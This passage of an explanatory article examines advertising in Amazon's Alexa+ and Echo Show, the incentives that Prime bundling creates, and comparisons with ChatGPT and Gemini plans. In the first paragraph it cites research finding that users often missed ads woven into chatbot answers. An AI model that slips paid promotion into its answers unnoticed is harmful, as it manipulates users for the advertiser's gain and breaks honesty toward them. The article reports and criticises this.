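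Amazon's figures don't test this claim. Amazon reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a sponsored prompt continue the conversation about that brand, and that adding prompts to one type of advertisement increases purchases by 6%. But misleading advertisements can increase sales too. Return rates, or customers' opinions of the product a month later, would be better evidence. Asking people whether the assistant's answer was helpful might not be enough. In research cited by Qiu and Mei, users often failed to notice advertisements woven into a chatbot's answers, and sometimes found those answers at least as helpful as ones without advertising.

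In the fall of 2025, Echo Show owners complained of full-screen ads between their family photos, and Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, a reviewer at The Verge who owned several of the devices, also saw a steep increase in ads, according to Tom's Guide's *Obnoxious full-screen ads are making the Amazon Echo Show useless* (2025). In Engadget's *Don’t buy an Echo Show (you can have mine)*, the reviewer remembered the device showing photos without interruption a year or so earlier. An Amazon representative replied that advertising had always been part of the Echo Show, but was less clear about whether the company had changed how it displayed the ads.

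Complaints on Reddit show that Amazon could add advertising to a device after people had bought it. Someone who chose an Echo Show as a photo frame couldn't have known how many ads it would display two years later. The complaints can't show how many owners mind, and they concern the home screen more than paid suggestions in conversation.

### What a subscription changes

Charging a subscription for an assistant should give a company a reason to serve users better, because it loses money when dissatisfied customers leave. Including Alexa+ in Prime weakens that incentive, because members also pay for delivery and video. Suppose Amazon earns $100 a year from a member and could earn another $10 by showing her ads on her Echo. The ads would be worthwhile for Amazon unless more than one member in eleven canceled Prime because of them. Few members are likely to give up fast delivery because of ads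 on their Echo. Many more might cancel if the $100 bought only Alexa+.

Paying doesn't remove the ads from an Echo Show either. Amazon's help page lists no exception for Prime members or for people who pay $19.99 a month. OpenAI gives users more of a choice, since they can avoid ads in ChatGPT by paying for one of its more expensive plans. Even without ads, Amazon would earn a margin or a fee on the camera that Alexa recommended, so it would still have a stake in what subscribers buy.

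Google charges for Gemini Live, which is a more direct exchange because people will pay only if they find the conversations useful. But charging also gives Google more reason to improve its paid features than its free ones.

Jassy has suggested that Amazon might add another "subscription element" to Alexa+, and EMARKETER thought this could lead to separate versions with and without advertising. Users who dislike ads could then pay to avoid them. Shoppers could also use the price of the ad-free version to estimate roughly what Amazon expects to earn by advertising to them, which they have never been able to do when comparing an Echo with a Google speaker.
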